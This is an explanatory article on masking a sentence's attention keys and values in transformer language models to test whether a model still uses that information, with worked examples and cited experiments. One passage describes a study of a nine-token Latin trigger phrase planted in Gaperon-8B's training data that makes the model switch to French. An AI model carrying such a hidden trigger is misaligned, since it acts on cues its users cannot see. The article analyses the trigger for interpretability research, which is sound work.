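# Masking a sentence's attention keys and values to test whether a language model still holds its information

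## How a transformer carries a sentence forward

Masking a sentence's attention keys and values is an experiment on transformer language models, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. The model processes a text in which one sentence, the source sentence, contains information needed to answer a later question. A researcher then blocks later parts of the text from using the keys and values stored for that sentence, and checks whether the model still answers correctly. The aim is to find where the model holds this information when it answers, and whether it depends on the information stored there.

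This question arises in several practical problems. If a user's deadline changes, software might hide the outdated record from the model instead of making it reprocess the whole conversation. *Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how such hiding affects the model's answers. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) aims to identify which parts of a prompt an output depends on, so that security tools can follow untrusted data through a call to a model. *Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026) gives models a fixed-size memory that drops its oldest entries, then measures what the models can still retrieve.

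DeLise and Cromelin's prompts also make a good running example. The text begins with "The secret code is: ER", followed by neutral filler about trees, roads, weather and tools. It ends with "Question: What is the secret code? Answer:", and the model should produce ER as the next token. DeLise and Cromelin compared the model's scores for four candidate codes, which they did not list in the prompt, and counted a trial as correct when the true code scored highest. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

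### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; ER is a single token here. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. At this stage the vector depends only on the token, so ER would have the same vector in a text about hospitals. *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026) describes such a vector as carrying no context. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 36 in the open model Qwen3-8B, and each layer adds something to it. The vector for one token position at one layer is called a hidden state. Much of the literature calls the same running vector the residual stream.

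Write $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for the hidden state at position $i$ as it enters layer $\ell$. Leaving out some normalisation, a layer does two things:

$$\tilde h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_1^{(\ell)},\dots,h_i^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde h_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on one position at a time. Attention is the step that brings in information from other positions. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. So whatever the model produces after "Answer:" must be present, in some form, in that one vector.

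### Queries, keys and values

Each layer contains several attention heads, 32 in Qwen3-8B. A head multiplies every hidden state by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors of length $d$ for each position: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The query at position $t$ meets the keys at all positions up to $t$, and the head computes

$$a_{ti} = \frac{\exp\big(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}\big)}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp\big(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\big)}, \qquad o_t = W_O \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti}\, v_i$$

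The number $a_{ti}$ is the attention weight from position $t$ to position $i$. The weights from any one position add up to 1. If three positions have scaled scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and the head's output consists mostly of the first position's value. The matrix $W_O$ converts that output back to the size of the hidden state, and the layer adds the result to the hidden state.

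Both sums stop at $t$, so the attention is causal, meaning that no token receives anything from a later token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the same rule as a mask that adds minus infinity to the score of every future position, which forces that position's weight to zero.

Keys work like an index, and values like the content filed under it. Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* by swapping keys, values or both between pairs of equal-length prompts, one factual and one counterfactual. Swapping the values alone led the models to answer as though they had received the other prompt.

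### What later tokens can and cannot do

In a standard transformer, attention is the only operation that moves information from one token position to another. Everything else in a layer acts on each position separately. Xu and colleagues turned this into a theorem and checked the proof by computer in Lean 4. Suppose that the hidden state at an earlier position $s$ changes slightly, so that its value in one head shifts by $\delta v_s$ and its key by $\delta k_s$. To first order, that head's output at a later position $t$ then shifts by

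$$\delta o_t \approx a_{ts}\, W_O\Big[\,\delta v_s + \frac{q_t \cdot \delta k_s}{\sqrt d}\,\big(v_s - \bar o_t\big)\Big]$$

where $\bar o_t$ is the weighted mix of values before $W_O$ acts on it. The first term in the bracket is the influence through the value, and the second is the influence through the key. The attention weight $a_{ts}$ multiplies both. Chaining the result over layers, Xu and colleagues showed that if no route of attention weights leads from a span of text to a given position, small changes in the span leave that position unchanged.

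Because attention is causal, later tokens also cannot change an earlier position's hidden states. The vector that enters the first layer at position $i$ depends only on token $i$. If all states up to position $i$ at some layer depend only on tokens up to $i$, the equations above imply the same for the next layer, so it holds at every layer. In the running example, the words "The secret code is" come before ER, so their hidden states contain no information about which code it is. Within the source sentence, only ER's position can hold the code. At the first layer, that position represents only the token ER. After attending to the earlier words, it can represent ER as the secret code.

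A position's keys and values don't change once computed, so the model needs to compute them only once. Software stores them for all tokens so far, at every layer, in the KV cache. For each new token, the model computes only that token's keys and values and looks up the rest. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, with caching the work for a new token grows in proportion to the text's length rather than with its square.

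Some architectures break one rule or the other. *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys* (2025) proposes updating the keys of earlier tokens as new tokens arrive. Hybrid models replace some attention layers with recurrent or state-space layers, which keep a running summary of the text and so move information between positions without attention. Zhou and colleagues masked records in one such hybrid, Qwen3.8-27B, but only in its full-attention layers, and the other layers kept the states they had already built. Sliding-window layers, which give zero weight to anything beyond a fixed distance, follow both rules.

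### Three routes to a correct answer

If the model answers ER, the code may have come directly from the source. In that case, at some layer, a head at the last token produces a query that matches the key at ER's position, and the value stored there contributes to the final hidden state.

The last token may also have received the code by relay. For example, while the model processes the filler, the token "roads" might attend to ER at layer 5 and take in its value. From layer 6 upward, the hidden state at "roads" can then contain the code, as can the keys and values computed from it. The last token can pick up the code from "roads" without attending to ER at all. This copying uses up layers because a head can draw only on earlier positions at its own layer, a constraint that *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes. The relaying token could also be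 in the question, such as the word "code", which comes after ER too. Zhou and colleagues stress that the later states were computed while the source was visible, so hiding the source afterwards doesn't change them. Direct reading may still account for the larger share in ordinary use. Xu and colleagues found that, on Qwen3-8B, it carried a median of 71% of the effect of removing an input.

The source sentence may also have contributed nothing, with the model guessing or finding the answer elsewhere. In one control, DeLise and Cromelin showed their five models only the last 512 tokens of the prompt, which left the code just out of view, and average accuracy was 24.4%, almost exactly chance. The rate of lucky answers is not always so easy to work out in advance. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, used prompts that state "KEY1 = [apple]" and then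 "KEY2 = [banana]", with filler after each, and ask for KEY1. To measure the rate of lucky answers, they replaced the word "apple" with a placeholder and kept everything else. A model that favours recent words leans towards "banana", so it can guess "apple" much less often than if it chose evenly among the candidates. Their worked example assumes a rate of 5%.

Other text is harder to rule out as a source, because a prompt can look clean and still contain the information. When Zhou and colleagues tested questions about earlier facts, the answer string also appeared in the remaining text in 520 of 600 cases. Its presence does not necessarily reveal the answer. One of their histories says that Mike Mignola created Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics. Hiding the first fact leaves the company's name visible but removes the link needed to select it. A full duplicate is a bigger problem,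 because if there are two interchangeable copies of the code, removing either one changes nothing, even though the answer depends on having at least one. Xu and colleagues tested removing one span at a time on duplicated content. The method distinguished inputs that mattered from those that did not with an area under the ROC curve of 54.0 to 68.8, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

Because information can take several routes, the statement that the code "persists in the hidden state" is ambiguous. At ER's own position it is nearly trivially true, because nothing later can overwrite that position, and the record lasts as long as the cache does, whether or not any token attends to it. At the position of "roads", the statement makes the substantive claim that the model copied the code forward. In both cases, what lasts is strictly the keys and values rather than the hidden state. *InferScale*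 (2026) gives a formal definition in which earlier positions enter a later computation only through their keys and values. Later tokens cannot access anything the key and value matrices leave out, and the last layer's output at ER's position never becomes a key or value. It is clearer to speak of a trace, meaning any information from the source sentence that remains in the stored states, and to say which positions hold it.

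### Readable information and used information

Even a trace at a known position may play no part in the answer. Attention weights are easy to record, but they aren't direct evidence of whether it does, because they measure only how much of a value a head takes in. Xu and colleagues prove that a head can place almost all its weight on a position and still contribute nothing, either because its matrices erase the content or because a second head writes the exact opposite. They also construct a head that gives an input a weight of about two billionths, even though changing that input flips the output. Such low attention to an input that matters seems rare in practice. In their data, each of the 11,746 inputs that reached Qwen3-8B's output received attention of 0.01 or more from at least 11 of the model's 1,152 heads.

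Attention weights are harder to interpret in deeper layers. By the middle layers, the hidden state at "roads" mixes everything that position has taken in, so attention to "roads" may retrieve the code. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) made the related point that raw attention weights don't account for the residual connections, which carry each position's own content from layer to layer.

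Attention weights do have predictive value. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) plants the sentence "The secret code of the river is 4821" in long contexts and predicts failed retrieval from how strongly eight selected heads attend to that sentence. Xu and colleagues' own tool also uses attention weights. It learns from labelled examples which readings matter, and it scores 81.1 to 86.7 out of 100 on a measure that counts both missed and false detections. These results describe success over many prompts, so they do not establish that a particular answer needed a particular reading.

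The other common tool is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to recover information from hidden states. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave models a list of 100 pairs of random strings and asked for the string paired with a given one. At some layer, a probe on the last token's hidden state could almost always identify the correct pair's position in the list, even when the model answered wrongly. They called this pattern "know but don't tell", but acknowledged that a pair's location is not the same as its content.

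Karim and colleagues probed the final layer of Qwen2.5-3B on trials where the model picked a wrong candidate across 256 filler tokens. The probe recovered the correct candidate 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. They define the available information as $I(V;H)$, the mutual information between the correct value $V$ and the hidden state $H$ at the point of answering, and the used information as $I(V;Y)$, where $Y$ is the model's choice among the candidates. Because the model computes $Y$ from $H$, the used information cannot exceed the available information. For this setting, they roughly estimate 2.3 nats available and at least 0.45 used (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The estimate of available information comes only from failed trials, and they treat it as a proxy.

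A probe can succeed where the model fails because the probe has its own weights. The model's later layers have fixed matrices, so a pattern that none of them responds to has no effect on the output, even if a new classifier can easily detect it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) states that "decodability is a property of a reader". Probes can also miss information that the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both mismatches in vision transformers that count objects. Middle-layer states drive the prediction although probes read the count from them poorly, and probes read the count well from final-layer states that have no influence on the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) points to a remedy from 2021, amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe has found and then measures the model's behaviour. Tests with this method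 showed that good probe accuracy did not imply that the task needed the information.

Masking keys and values also involves intervening and then observing behaviour, but it removes access to chosen positions, so it needs no probe to define what the information looks like. It tests only whether this model, for this question, needs to attend to the source sentence's stored keys and values to answer correctly. The result depends on when access ends. A model that loses access only after processing the whole text may still draw on copies relayed to later positions, whereas one that loses access from the first filler token onward has had no chance to make any. A wrong answer does not prove that every trace has gone, since, as DeLise and Cromelin note, a stored state may contain information that the model cannot use to answer the question.

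## What masking a sentence does to the computation

Just before an attention head turns its scores into weights, a source mask sets the scores between chosen later tokens and the source sentence's positions to minus infinity. The mask doesn't change the text, the model's learned matrices or the stored keys and values. What it tests depends on several choices, which differ between published experiments.

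### Defining the mask

Write $z_{ti}$ for the score $q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt d$, also known as the attention logit. A researcher chooses a set of query positions $T$, a set of key positions $S$, a set of layers $L$ and a set of heads $H$. In head $h$ of layer $\ell$, the weights then become

$$a_{ti} = \frac{\exp(z_{ti} + M_{ti})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(z_{tj} + M_{tj})}, \qquad M_{ti} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } t \in T,\ i \in S,\ \ell \in L,\ h \in H \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

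The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so a masked position drops out of both the numerator and the denominator. *From Senses to Decisions* (Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition, apart from the set of heads, for models that take in video and sound. The causal mask also works this way. *VLA-Trace* (2026), which examines models that turn images and instructions into actions, notes that a mask added on top of the causal one can only remove positions the token could otherwise attend to.

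In the running example, $S$ contains the positions of "The secret code is: ER", and $T$ contains tokens that come after it. $T$ should exclude the source's own tokens, because otherwise ER could no longer attend to the words "secret code". The first token, which can attend only to itself, would have nothing to attend to, and its attention weights would be zero divided by zero.

The choice of $T$ strongly affects the result. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images, and masks the question from the final token only. The models still answer, because the tokens between the question and the answer relay the question's content. A mask with a single query position therefore measures only what that position reads directly. When $T$ covers more of the later tokens, the result also depends on whether the mask applies while the model processes the text (an early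 mask) or only afterwards (a read-time mask). The next section discusses this difference.

Most experiments include every head in $H$. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) instead masks single connections in a few heads selected by an earlier correlational search. Such a narrow mask can test a claim about those heads, but it can't test whether the model depends on the source at all, because other heads in the same layer can still attend to the source.

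### A worked example

Suppose the last token of the prompt can attend to five positions and ER is the second. One head gives the positions scores of 2, 3, 1, 1.5 and 0.5. The exponentials are 7.39, 20.09, 2.72, 4.48 and 1.65, which add up to 36.32. ER's weight is 20.09 divided by 36.32, or 0.553, and the first position's weight is 0.203.

With the mask on, ER's exponential is 0 and the sum falls to 16.24. The first position's weight rises to 7.39 divided by 16.24, or 0.455, although its exponential is unchanged. All the remaining weights grow by the same factor, $1/(1-0.553)$, or about 2.24, because they must still add up to 1.

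The mask removes ER's value from the head's output and scales up the other values the head was reading. The scaling is slight when the masked source had little attention weight and large when it had nearly all of it. At a weight of 0.95, the other values contribute 20 times as strongly as before. If the answer changes, this scaling may be part of the reason.

The changed head output then alters the last token's hidden state, so the next layer computes a different query from it. This can shift attention in later layers even where there is no mask.

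### Operations that look similar

Other interventions also reduce what the last token receives from the source, and papers sometimes describe them in the same words. The table shows each one applied to the same five scores.

| Operation on the source position | Weight of the first position | Weight of the source | Does the source's value reach the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.203 | 0.553 | Yes |
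| Mask the score | 0.455 | 0 | No |
| Set the key to zero | 0.429 | 0.058 | Yes |
| Set the value to zero | 0.203 | 0.553 | No |
| Delete the cache row, keep all positions | 0.455 | 0 | No |

Setting ER's key to zero makes its score 0, because the dot product of any query with a zero vector is 0. The exponential of 0 is 1, so ER keeps a weight of 0.058. The new weight depends on the other scores, and zeroing a key can even increase it. For example, subtracting 4 from all five scores leaves the original weights unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. But ER's score is now −1, so zeroing its key raises the score to 0 and the weight from 0.553 to 0.771.

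Setting ER's value to zero leaves its attention weight at 0.553, but ER now adds nothing to the output. The other four values keep their original weights, so the output is the one that masking would give, multiplied by 0.447. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced this method as Value Zeroing, to measure how much each token draws on each other token. The paper argues for changing only the value because changes to the input vectors would also alter the queries and keys, and with them the attention pattern under study.

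For one head and one masked position, the outputs under value zeroing and masking differ only in length. But when a layer adds its heads together, the combined vectors can also differ in direction, because value zeroing shrinks some heads more than others. A head that gave ER a weight of 0.9 loses most of its output, while a head that gave ER 0.01 loses almost nothing. Both operations stop the source's value from getting through, but their results are not interchangeable.

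Deleting the source's rows from the KV cache removes them from the sum, which gives the same weights as a mask if nothing else changes, but deletion often changes the next token's position too. This matters because many models encode position by rotating queries and keys, so that a score depends on the distance between two tokens. Suppose the cache holds 40 tokens, at positions 0 to 39, and a researcher deletes six of them. Software that numbers the next token by counting cache rows will place it at 34 instead of 40. Any remaining tokens at positions 35 to 39 then lie ahead of the new token, which never happens in a causal model's training. Keeping the original position numbers avoids this.

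Deletion also removes the source's keys and values from the cache, whereas masking only hides them from certain queries. If the researcher lifts the mask and repeats the query, the head again gives ER a weight of 0.553. Even deletion leaves any relayed copies of the source's information in place.

Some experiments remove a whole attention head. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, describe two ways to do this. Full ablation sets the head's output to zero. Pattern-preserving ablation runs the model twice. The first run records all attention weights, and the second removes the head but reuses the recorded weights everywhere else, so later layers receive altered values but cannot redirect their attention. The two methods gave similar results in their study. Both remove everything the head reads, from every position, so they test what the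 head contributes, whereas a source mask leaves the head in place and removes its access to one sentence.

### Where the method comes from

Geva, Bastings and colleagues proposed the operation in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). They called it attention knockout, after genetic experiments that disable a gene to learn what it does. They wanted to know how a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". The model learned the answer in training, and the prompt does not contain it. Masking "Beats Music" therefore removes the name the model needs to look up the fact, whereas masking ER removes the answer itself.

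Geva and colleagues used 1,209 such prompts for GPT-2, which has 48 layers, and 1,199 for GPT-J, which has 28, keeping only prompts that the model completed correctly. They stopped the last token from attending to the subject's tokens in every head across a window of neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. They moved this window through the model and recorded the relative change in the probability of the original answer at each step. Masking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut that probability by up to 60%, which would lower a probability of 0.50 to 0.20. Masking the other words, such as "is owned by", cut it by 35% to 45%, at earlier layers. They concluded that the last token first receives information about the relation in the prompt and later receives information about the subject.

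They then masked all the subject's tokens except one. In GPT-2, the prediction usually stayed the same if the last subject token was left visible. Otherwise, it typically lost 50% to 100% of its probability. Causal attention makes this result likely, because the last token of a name is the only one in the name that can attend to all the others.

In another follow-up, Geva and colleagues found that blocking the first position in the prompt lowered the probability substantially, whichever word stood there. When they left that position visible, the largest fall from masking the subject was 40% instead of 60%. The pattern across layers was the same, but some of the original effect was unrelated to the subject's meaning.

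Papers differ in how they use "source" and "target". Geva and colleagues call the position that attends the "source" and the position it attends to the "target". Suharitdamrong and colleagues use the two words the other way round, as does this report in the term "source mask".

### Why a few layers are not enough

If only one layer is masked, the other layers can still move the same information. Geva and colleagues listed this leakage as a limitation of their method and masked windows of layers because of it. They tried windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers, and wider windows lowered the probability of the model's prediction more. Masking the relation words in a single layer of GPT-2 made no noticeable difference, but wider windows showed that the model relied on those words.

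In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) test their model Laya, an encoder whose tokens attend in both directions and which generates no text. Laya chooses among answer options, each with a short name and a one-sentence description, and scores each option at a marker token placed in front of it. Khan and colleagues moved each name onto a different option's description and counted how often the model followed the name. Their fine-tuned version did so on 66.9% of 320 questions.

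Khan and colleagues then stopped each marker from attending to its own option's name. Masking layer 16 of 28, the most effective single layer, lowered the rate by 41.2 percentage points. Masking layers 14 to 17 lowered it to 16.2%, and masking all 28 layers lowered it to 5.6% on one half of the questions and 1.9% on the other. Shifting the window by two layers made a large difference. On that second half, where the unmasked rate was 75.0%, masking layers 12 to 15 left it at 65.0%, while masking layers 14 to 17 left it at 19.4%. With only layers 12 to 15 masked, the marker can still attend to the name in layers 16 and 17. Khan and colleagues concluded that several layers read the name redundantly.

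Masks that start at too late a layer can miss the transfer of information. In the smaller of the two Qwen2.5-Omni versions that Suharitdamrong and colleagues studied, the last token's attention to video jumps at layer 31 and stays high to the end. Masking video from the last token in those layers left accuracy on a four-choice test unchanged at 42.24%, and masking both video and sound from all text tokens gave 42.52%. The attention was going to a few tokens with unusually large hidden states, which draw attention regardless of their content. By masking earlier layers, Suharitdamrong and colleagues found that information moves from the video and sound to the question's tokens in the middle layers, then from the question's tokens to the last token in the late layers. They found no direct flow from the video or sound to the last token.

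In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) systematically varied the set of layers. They studied Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model whose developers planted a nine-token Latin phrase in its training data. When the phrase appears after an English text, the model continues in French. To measure the switch, they subtracted the average logit (the output score before conversion to probabilities) of a set of English tokens from that of a set of French tokens. The median difference was +5.5 with the phrase and −0.7 without it.

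They blocked the phrase's keys and values in two cumulative orders. When they started at layer 0 and added layers upward, the score was strongly negative from the beginning, and the model stayed in English however many layers they added. When they started at the last layer and extended the mask downward, there was no effect at first, and the French signal weakened only gradually down to layer 17. By the late layers, the last token's hidden state already carried the information from the phrase, so the model no longer needed to attend to the phrase. Masking only the last few layers would therefore have left the switch to French intact, wrongly suggesting that the model didn't use the phrase's keys and values.

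The evidence for a difference between the two orders is stronger than the evidence for the particular layers. Kulumba and colleagues identify layers 0 and 17 as critical, but when they restored the last token's hidden state layer by layer in another experiment, they located the assembly of the phrase in layers 3 to 7. They also call layer 17's contribution unstable across prompts. Their account of the blocking is ambiguous, since they describe it both as zeroing the cache entries and as masking them, and a zeroed key can still receive attention. As described, the operation also seems to affect every query in the layer, including those of the phrase's own tokens. Blocking layer 0 may therefore have kept the nine tokens from combining with one another, which is a different failure from the last token being unable to read them.

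To test whether an answer depends on the source's keys and values, a mask should therefore cover all layers. If an all-layer mask shows that it does, masking smaller windows of layers can help find where the model reads the source. *VLA-Trace* similarly uses all-layer masks to test whether a pathway is necessary and single-layer masks to test whether the dependence is local. If masking a window changes nothing, that is only weak evidence that the answer doesn't depend on the source, because the model may read it in earlier or later layers.

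### Practical traps

#### Sentence and token boundaries

The mask is specified by token positions, but sentence boundaries do not always match token boundaries. For example, a tokenizer may join a full stop to the line break that follows it. If the masked span ends at ER, the full stop after it remains visible, and that token could attend to ER and store information about the code. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* lists trailing punctuation among the tokens that carry a question's content forward.

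Masking too wide a span can also remove an attention sink, a token that many heads give a large weight regardless of its content. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that in the open model Mistral-7B, the marker at the start of the text and the first newline are both sinks. At layer 2, their hidden states are hundreds of times as large as the median token's, while later newlines are ordinary. The code in the running example is in the opening sentence, so too wide a span could remove a sink along with it. The 60% and 40% in Geva and colleagues' experiment show how much the first position alone can add. One remedy is to leave the opening marker and the first newline out of the mask. Another is to put neutral text before the source sentence.

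#### Attention code that ignores the mask

Software can also drop or misread a mask without any error message. Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, part of the documentation for the Transformers library, describes several ways this happens. A custom mask made of decimal numbers must contain 0 where attention is allowed and minus infinity where it is not. Many programmers instead use 1 for "attend" and 0 for "hide", the convention for marking padding. The library adds those numbers to the scores. In the worked example, the four other scores each go up by 1 and ER's stays at 3, so ER's weight drops from 0.553 to 0.313. The experiment would show a plausible partial effect even though nothing was hidden.

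Fast attention code makes a source mask harder to apply. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *FLASHMASK* that FlashAttention saves memory but natively supports only certain types of mask. In the Transformers library, FlashAttention-2 accepts a list of padding positions but not the full table of queries against keys that a source mask requires. The library's standard format for such a table also applies one mask to all heads, so masking only selected heads requires rewriting the attention function. According to the documentation, the library passes no mask to a new attention function registered without a matching mask function, so even the causal rule can silently disappear.

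Two simple checks catch most of these errors. First, the attention weights on the source should be exactly zero for every masked query, layer and head. Second, the modified code should reproduce the original model's outputs when no positions are masked. Khan and colleagues ran 48 inputs through the original model and their modified version. The output scores differed by at most 0.00006, and the chosen answer was always the same.

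#### Layers with local attention

In a sliding-window layer, masking a sentence removes nothing for tokens too far away to attend to it. In Laya, every third layer attends to the whole text, and the others reach only 64 tokens to each side. Khan and colleagues' inputs averaged 101 tokens, so most of each text was within reach, and a mask on layer 16, a local layer, had plenty of attention to remove. If 500 tokens of filler separated the source from the question, the same mask would change nothing for the question's tokens, because their weights on the source at that layer would already be zero. Those tokens could read the source directly only in the full-attention layers, so masking a range of layers that excluded them would not test for direct reading.

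The library uses a custom mask exactly as supplied and skips its own mask-building functions, including the one for sliding windows. A researcher who supplies a single mask for a model with sliding-window layers must therefore write the window limits into it for those layers. Otherwise, those layers may attend to distant text outside their normal window, and the masked model will differ from the original in more than the missing sentence.

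## Information in the sentence's own states and information copied onward

A source mask hides only ER's own position. Whether the model can still use copies of the code at later positions, such as "roads", depends on when the masking starts.

### Read-time and early masks

With a read-time mask, the model first processes the text normally, and the researcher then stops further tokens from attending to the source. By that point the filler has passed through every layer. Any information copied from ER to "roads" stays in the keys and values stored for "roads", which the question's tokens can still attend to.

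An early mask applies from the first token after the source, so no later token can attend to ER and no copy can form. The filler's hidden states then differ from those in a normal run, so a researcher can't produce an early mask by hiding rows in a finished cache. The model has to process everything after the source again.

| Route to the code | Mask on the last token only | Read-time mask, on before the question | Early mask |
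|---|---|---|---|
| The last token attends to ER | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| "code" in the question attends to ER, and the last token attends to "code" | Open | Closed | Closed |
| "roads" attends to ER, and a later token attends to "roads" | Open | Open | Closed |
| The model guesses, or finds the code in other text | Open | Open | Open |

The second row shows why it matters whether the question counts as part of the text. Zhou and colleagues kept their read-time masks on throughout the question, the scoring of candidate answers and the generated answer. If they had applied the masks only after the question, the question's tokens could have attended to the hidden record and carried its information forward.

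### Why an early mask closes every path

In a standard transformer, only attention moves information between positions, so an early mask that covers all layers, all heads and all later tokens prevents information from leaving the sentence's positions.

The proof goes layer by layer. Let $S$ be the source's positions, and suppose that at layer $\ell$ no hidden state outside $S$ depends on the source's tokens. This is true at the first layer, where each state depends only on its own token. A head at a position $t$ outside $S$ then computes

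$$o_t = W_O \sum_{i \le t,\; i \notin S} a_{ti}\, v_i$$

The causal mask leaves $S$ out of the sum if $t$ comes before the source, and the early mask leaves it out if $t$ comes after. The weights $a_{ti}$ also depend only on positions outside $S$, because the masked scores drop out of the denominator. So $o_t$ does not depend on the source. The MLP works on one position at a time, so the same holds at layer $\ell+1$ and, by induction, at every layer.

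A researcher can test the mask by swapping ER for another single-token code. Every score after the source should stay the same, apart from rounding. If the researcher forgot to mask a layer or the full stop, the scores will usually differ. The mask hides the source's content but not its length, because later tokens keep their position numbers and the model could in principle respond to the size of the gap.

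Both masks block direct reading, and they differ in whether copies could form. The gap in accuracy between them therefore measures relay:

$$R = A_{\text{read-time}} - A_{\text{early}}$$

$R$ measures how much the copies can help once direct reading is blocked. In ordinary use, the model may read ER directly and not use the copies. $R$ can also be negative if the copies mislead the model. Because an early mask changes all the later states, part of the loss may come from processing text with a gap in it, which is one reason to run the filler controls described in the next section.

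### Rebuilding later states at fixed positions

Zhou and colleagues compared the two masks on 600 cases adapted from MQuAKE, a 2023 dataset of questions that require a chain of facts. There were 200 cases each for chains of two, three and four links. Each text gave some older facts and the other links in the chain, followed by updates. In the Abe Sapien example, an update names Andrew Stanton, who works for Pixar, as the creator. The answer to "Who employs the creator of Abe Sapien?" is now Pixar, but the answer according to the earlier records is still Dark Horse Comics. The masks hid the outdated records.

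One condition was an ordinary read-time mask. In the second, the model processed the text again from the first outdated record onward, with the outdated records hidden and all position numbers unchanged, which amounts to an early mask. The third kept the later states as they were, deleted the hidden rows and moved the later keys up to close the gap, to test whether a change of position does any harm by itself. An answer counted as correct if it matched the reference or a permitted alias and the model then stopped.

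| Model | Question about | Read-time mask | States rebuilt (early mask) | Rows compacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Earlier records | 74.0% | 32.7% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Earlier records | 80.2% | 60.3% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Earlier records | 82.3% | 44.8% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Current facts | 86.3% | 93.7% | 84.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Current facts | 66.3% | 69.7% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Current facts | 84.2% | 95.7% | 82.5% |

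Qwen3-4B answered 88.2% of the questions about earlier records correctly when nothing was hidden. Hiding the records after processing lowered its accuracy by 14 points, and preventing copies lowered it by another 41. Moving the rows had almost no effect in any of the three models, so the loss comes from the content of the later states, not their positions.

For questions about current facts, $R$ was negative. Both Qwen models did better when no later state could attend to the outdated record. Llama-3.2-3B's gain was smaller, and its confidence interval included zero. The stored copies that interfered with these questions helped with the other kind.

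Zhou and colleagues analysed a related operation, deleting the outdated records and processing the shortened text, for the 520 cases in which the remaining text still contained the historical answer. Almost all the net loss relative to the read-time mask fell within these cases, where the gap was 23.5 to 47.5 points depending on the model. Plausibly, the copies mostly held the link between facts, so they helped when the name "Dark Horse Comics" was still there to select. Knowledge from training is a less likely explanation, because the gap persisted on questions that the models got wrong without any text.

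Relay does not always preserve the information needed to answer a question. On 853 answerable questions about the revision histories of Wikipedia articles, the hybrid model Qwen3.8-27B gave complete answers to 68.3% with everything visible. Hiding whole earlier revisions after processing reduced this to 14.1%, while deleting them and recomputing the states reduced it to 21.3%. For Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the figures were 54.9%, 10.4% and 22.2%. States computed with the old revisions in view therefore gave no advantage over recomputed ones. Most of these questions ask what an earlier version contained or how the article changed, which requires far more detail than a single link in a chain.

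Copies can also be ordinary text. In a separate task, Zhou and colleagues included a note that stated a conclusion drawn from the old record. Llama-3.1-70B gave 46 correct answers out of 50 when only the record was masked, and 50 when the note was masked as well. Masking the record early would not have hidden the words of such a note.

### When the source drops out of the cache

DeLise and Cromelin studied the same question with a rolling cache, which keeps the states of the newest 512 tokens and discards the oldest each time a new token arrives. The cache never recomputes the states it keeps, so a token that attended to ER while ER was still in the cache retains any information it copied from ER. Their comparison condition processes only the last 512 tokens from scratch, so its states contain nothing copied from earlier text.

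Varying the amount of filler placed the code a set number of tokens outside the final window. At an offset of one, the last token can still attend to ER, and all five models scored 100%. At an offset of two, it cannot, and accuracy was 32% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 47% for Qwen2.5-3B, 82% for Llama 3.1 8B, 97% for Mistral 7B and 100% for Muse Glimmer 30B, compared with 25% for guessing.

Losing the opening tokens, which often act as attention sinks, is unlikely to explain the weaker scores. At an offset of one, the words before ER were already gone from the cache, and every model still answered perfectly.

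Results at small offsets are limited evidence about the filler. An offset of $k$ leaves only the last $k-1$ tokens without access to the code. At an offset of two, every token of the question except the final one could still attend to ER, so the model could have retrieved it at the word "code" in the question. The question and "Answer:" take up roughly ten tokens, so an offset of ten removes access for most of them. In a version with a longer introductory phrase, Muse Glimmer scored 96% at an offset of ten, Mistral 89% and Llama 56%, while both Qwen models were near chance.

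A third experiment put the code 32 to 256 tokens outside the window, so that no token of the question could attend to it. The prompt began by stating that the value after a certain marker would be the secret. Filler followed, then the marker and the code. When this filler was shorter than the window, Muse Glimmer averaged 95.4% and Mistral 54.2%. When it was 512 tokens or more, they averaged 62.9% and 39.9%, and the other three models stayed close to chance. In these trials the filler after the code must have carried the information to the question. The opening statement may have helped by identifying in advance which value would matter. The short-phrase experiment also labelled its code as secret before the filler began, so neither experiment shows what happens to a fact that the text doesn't mark as important.

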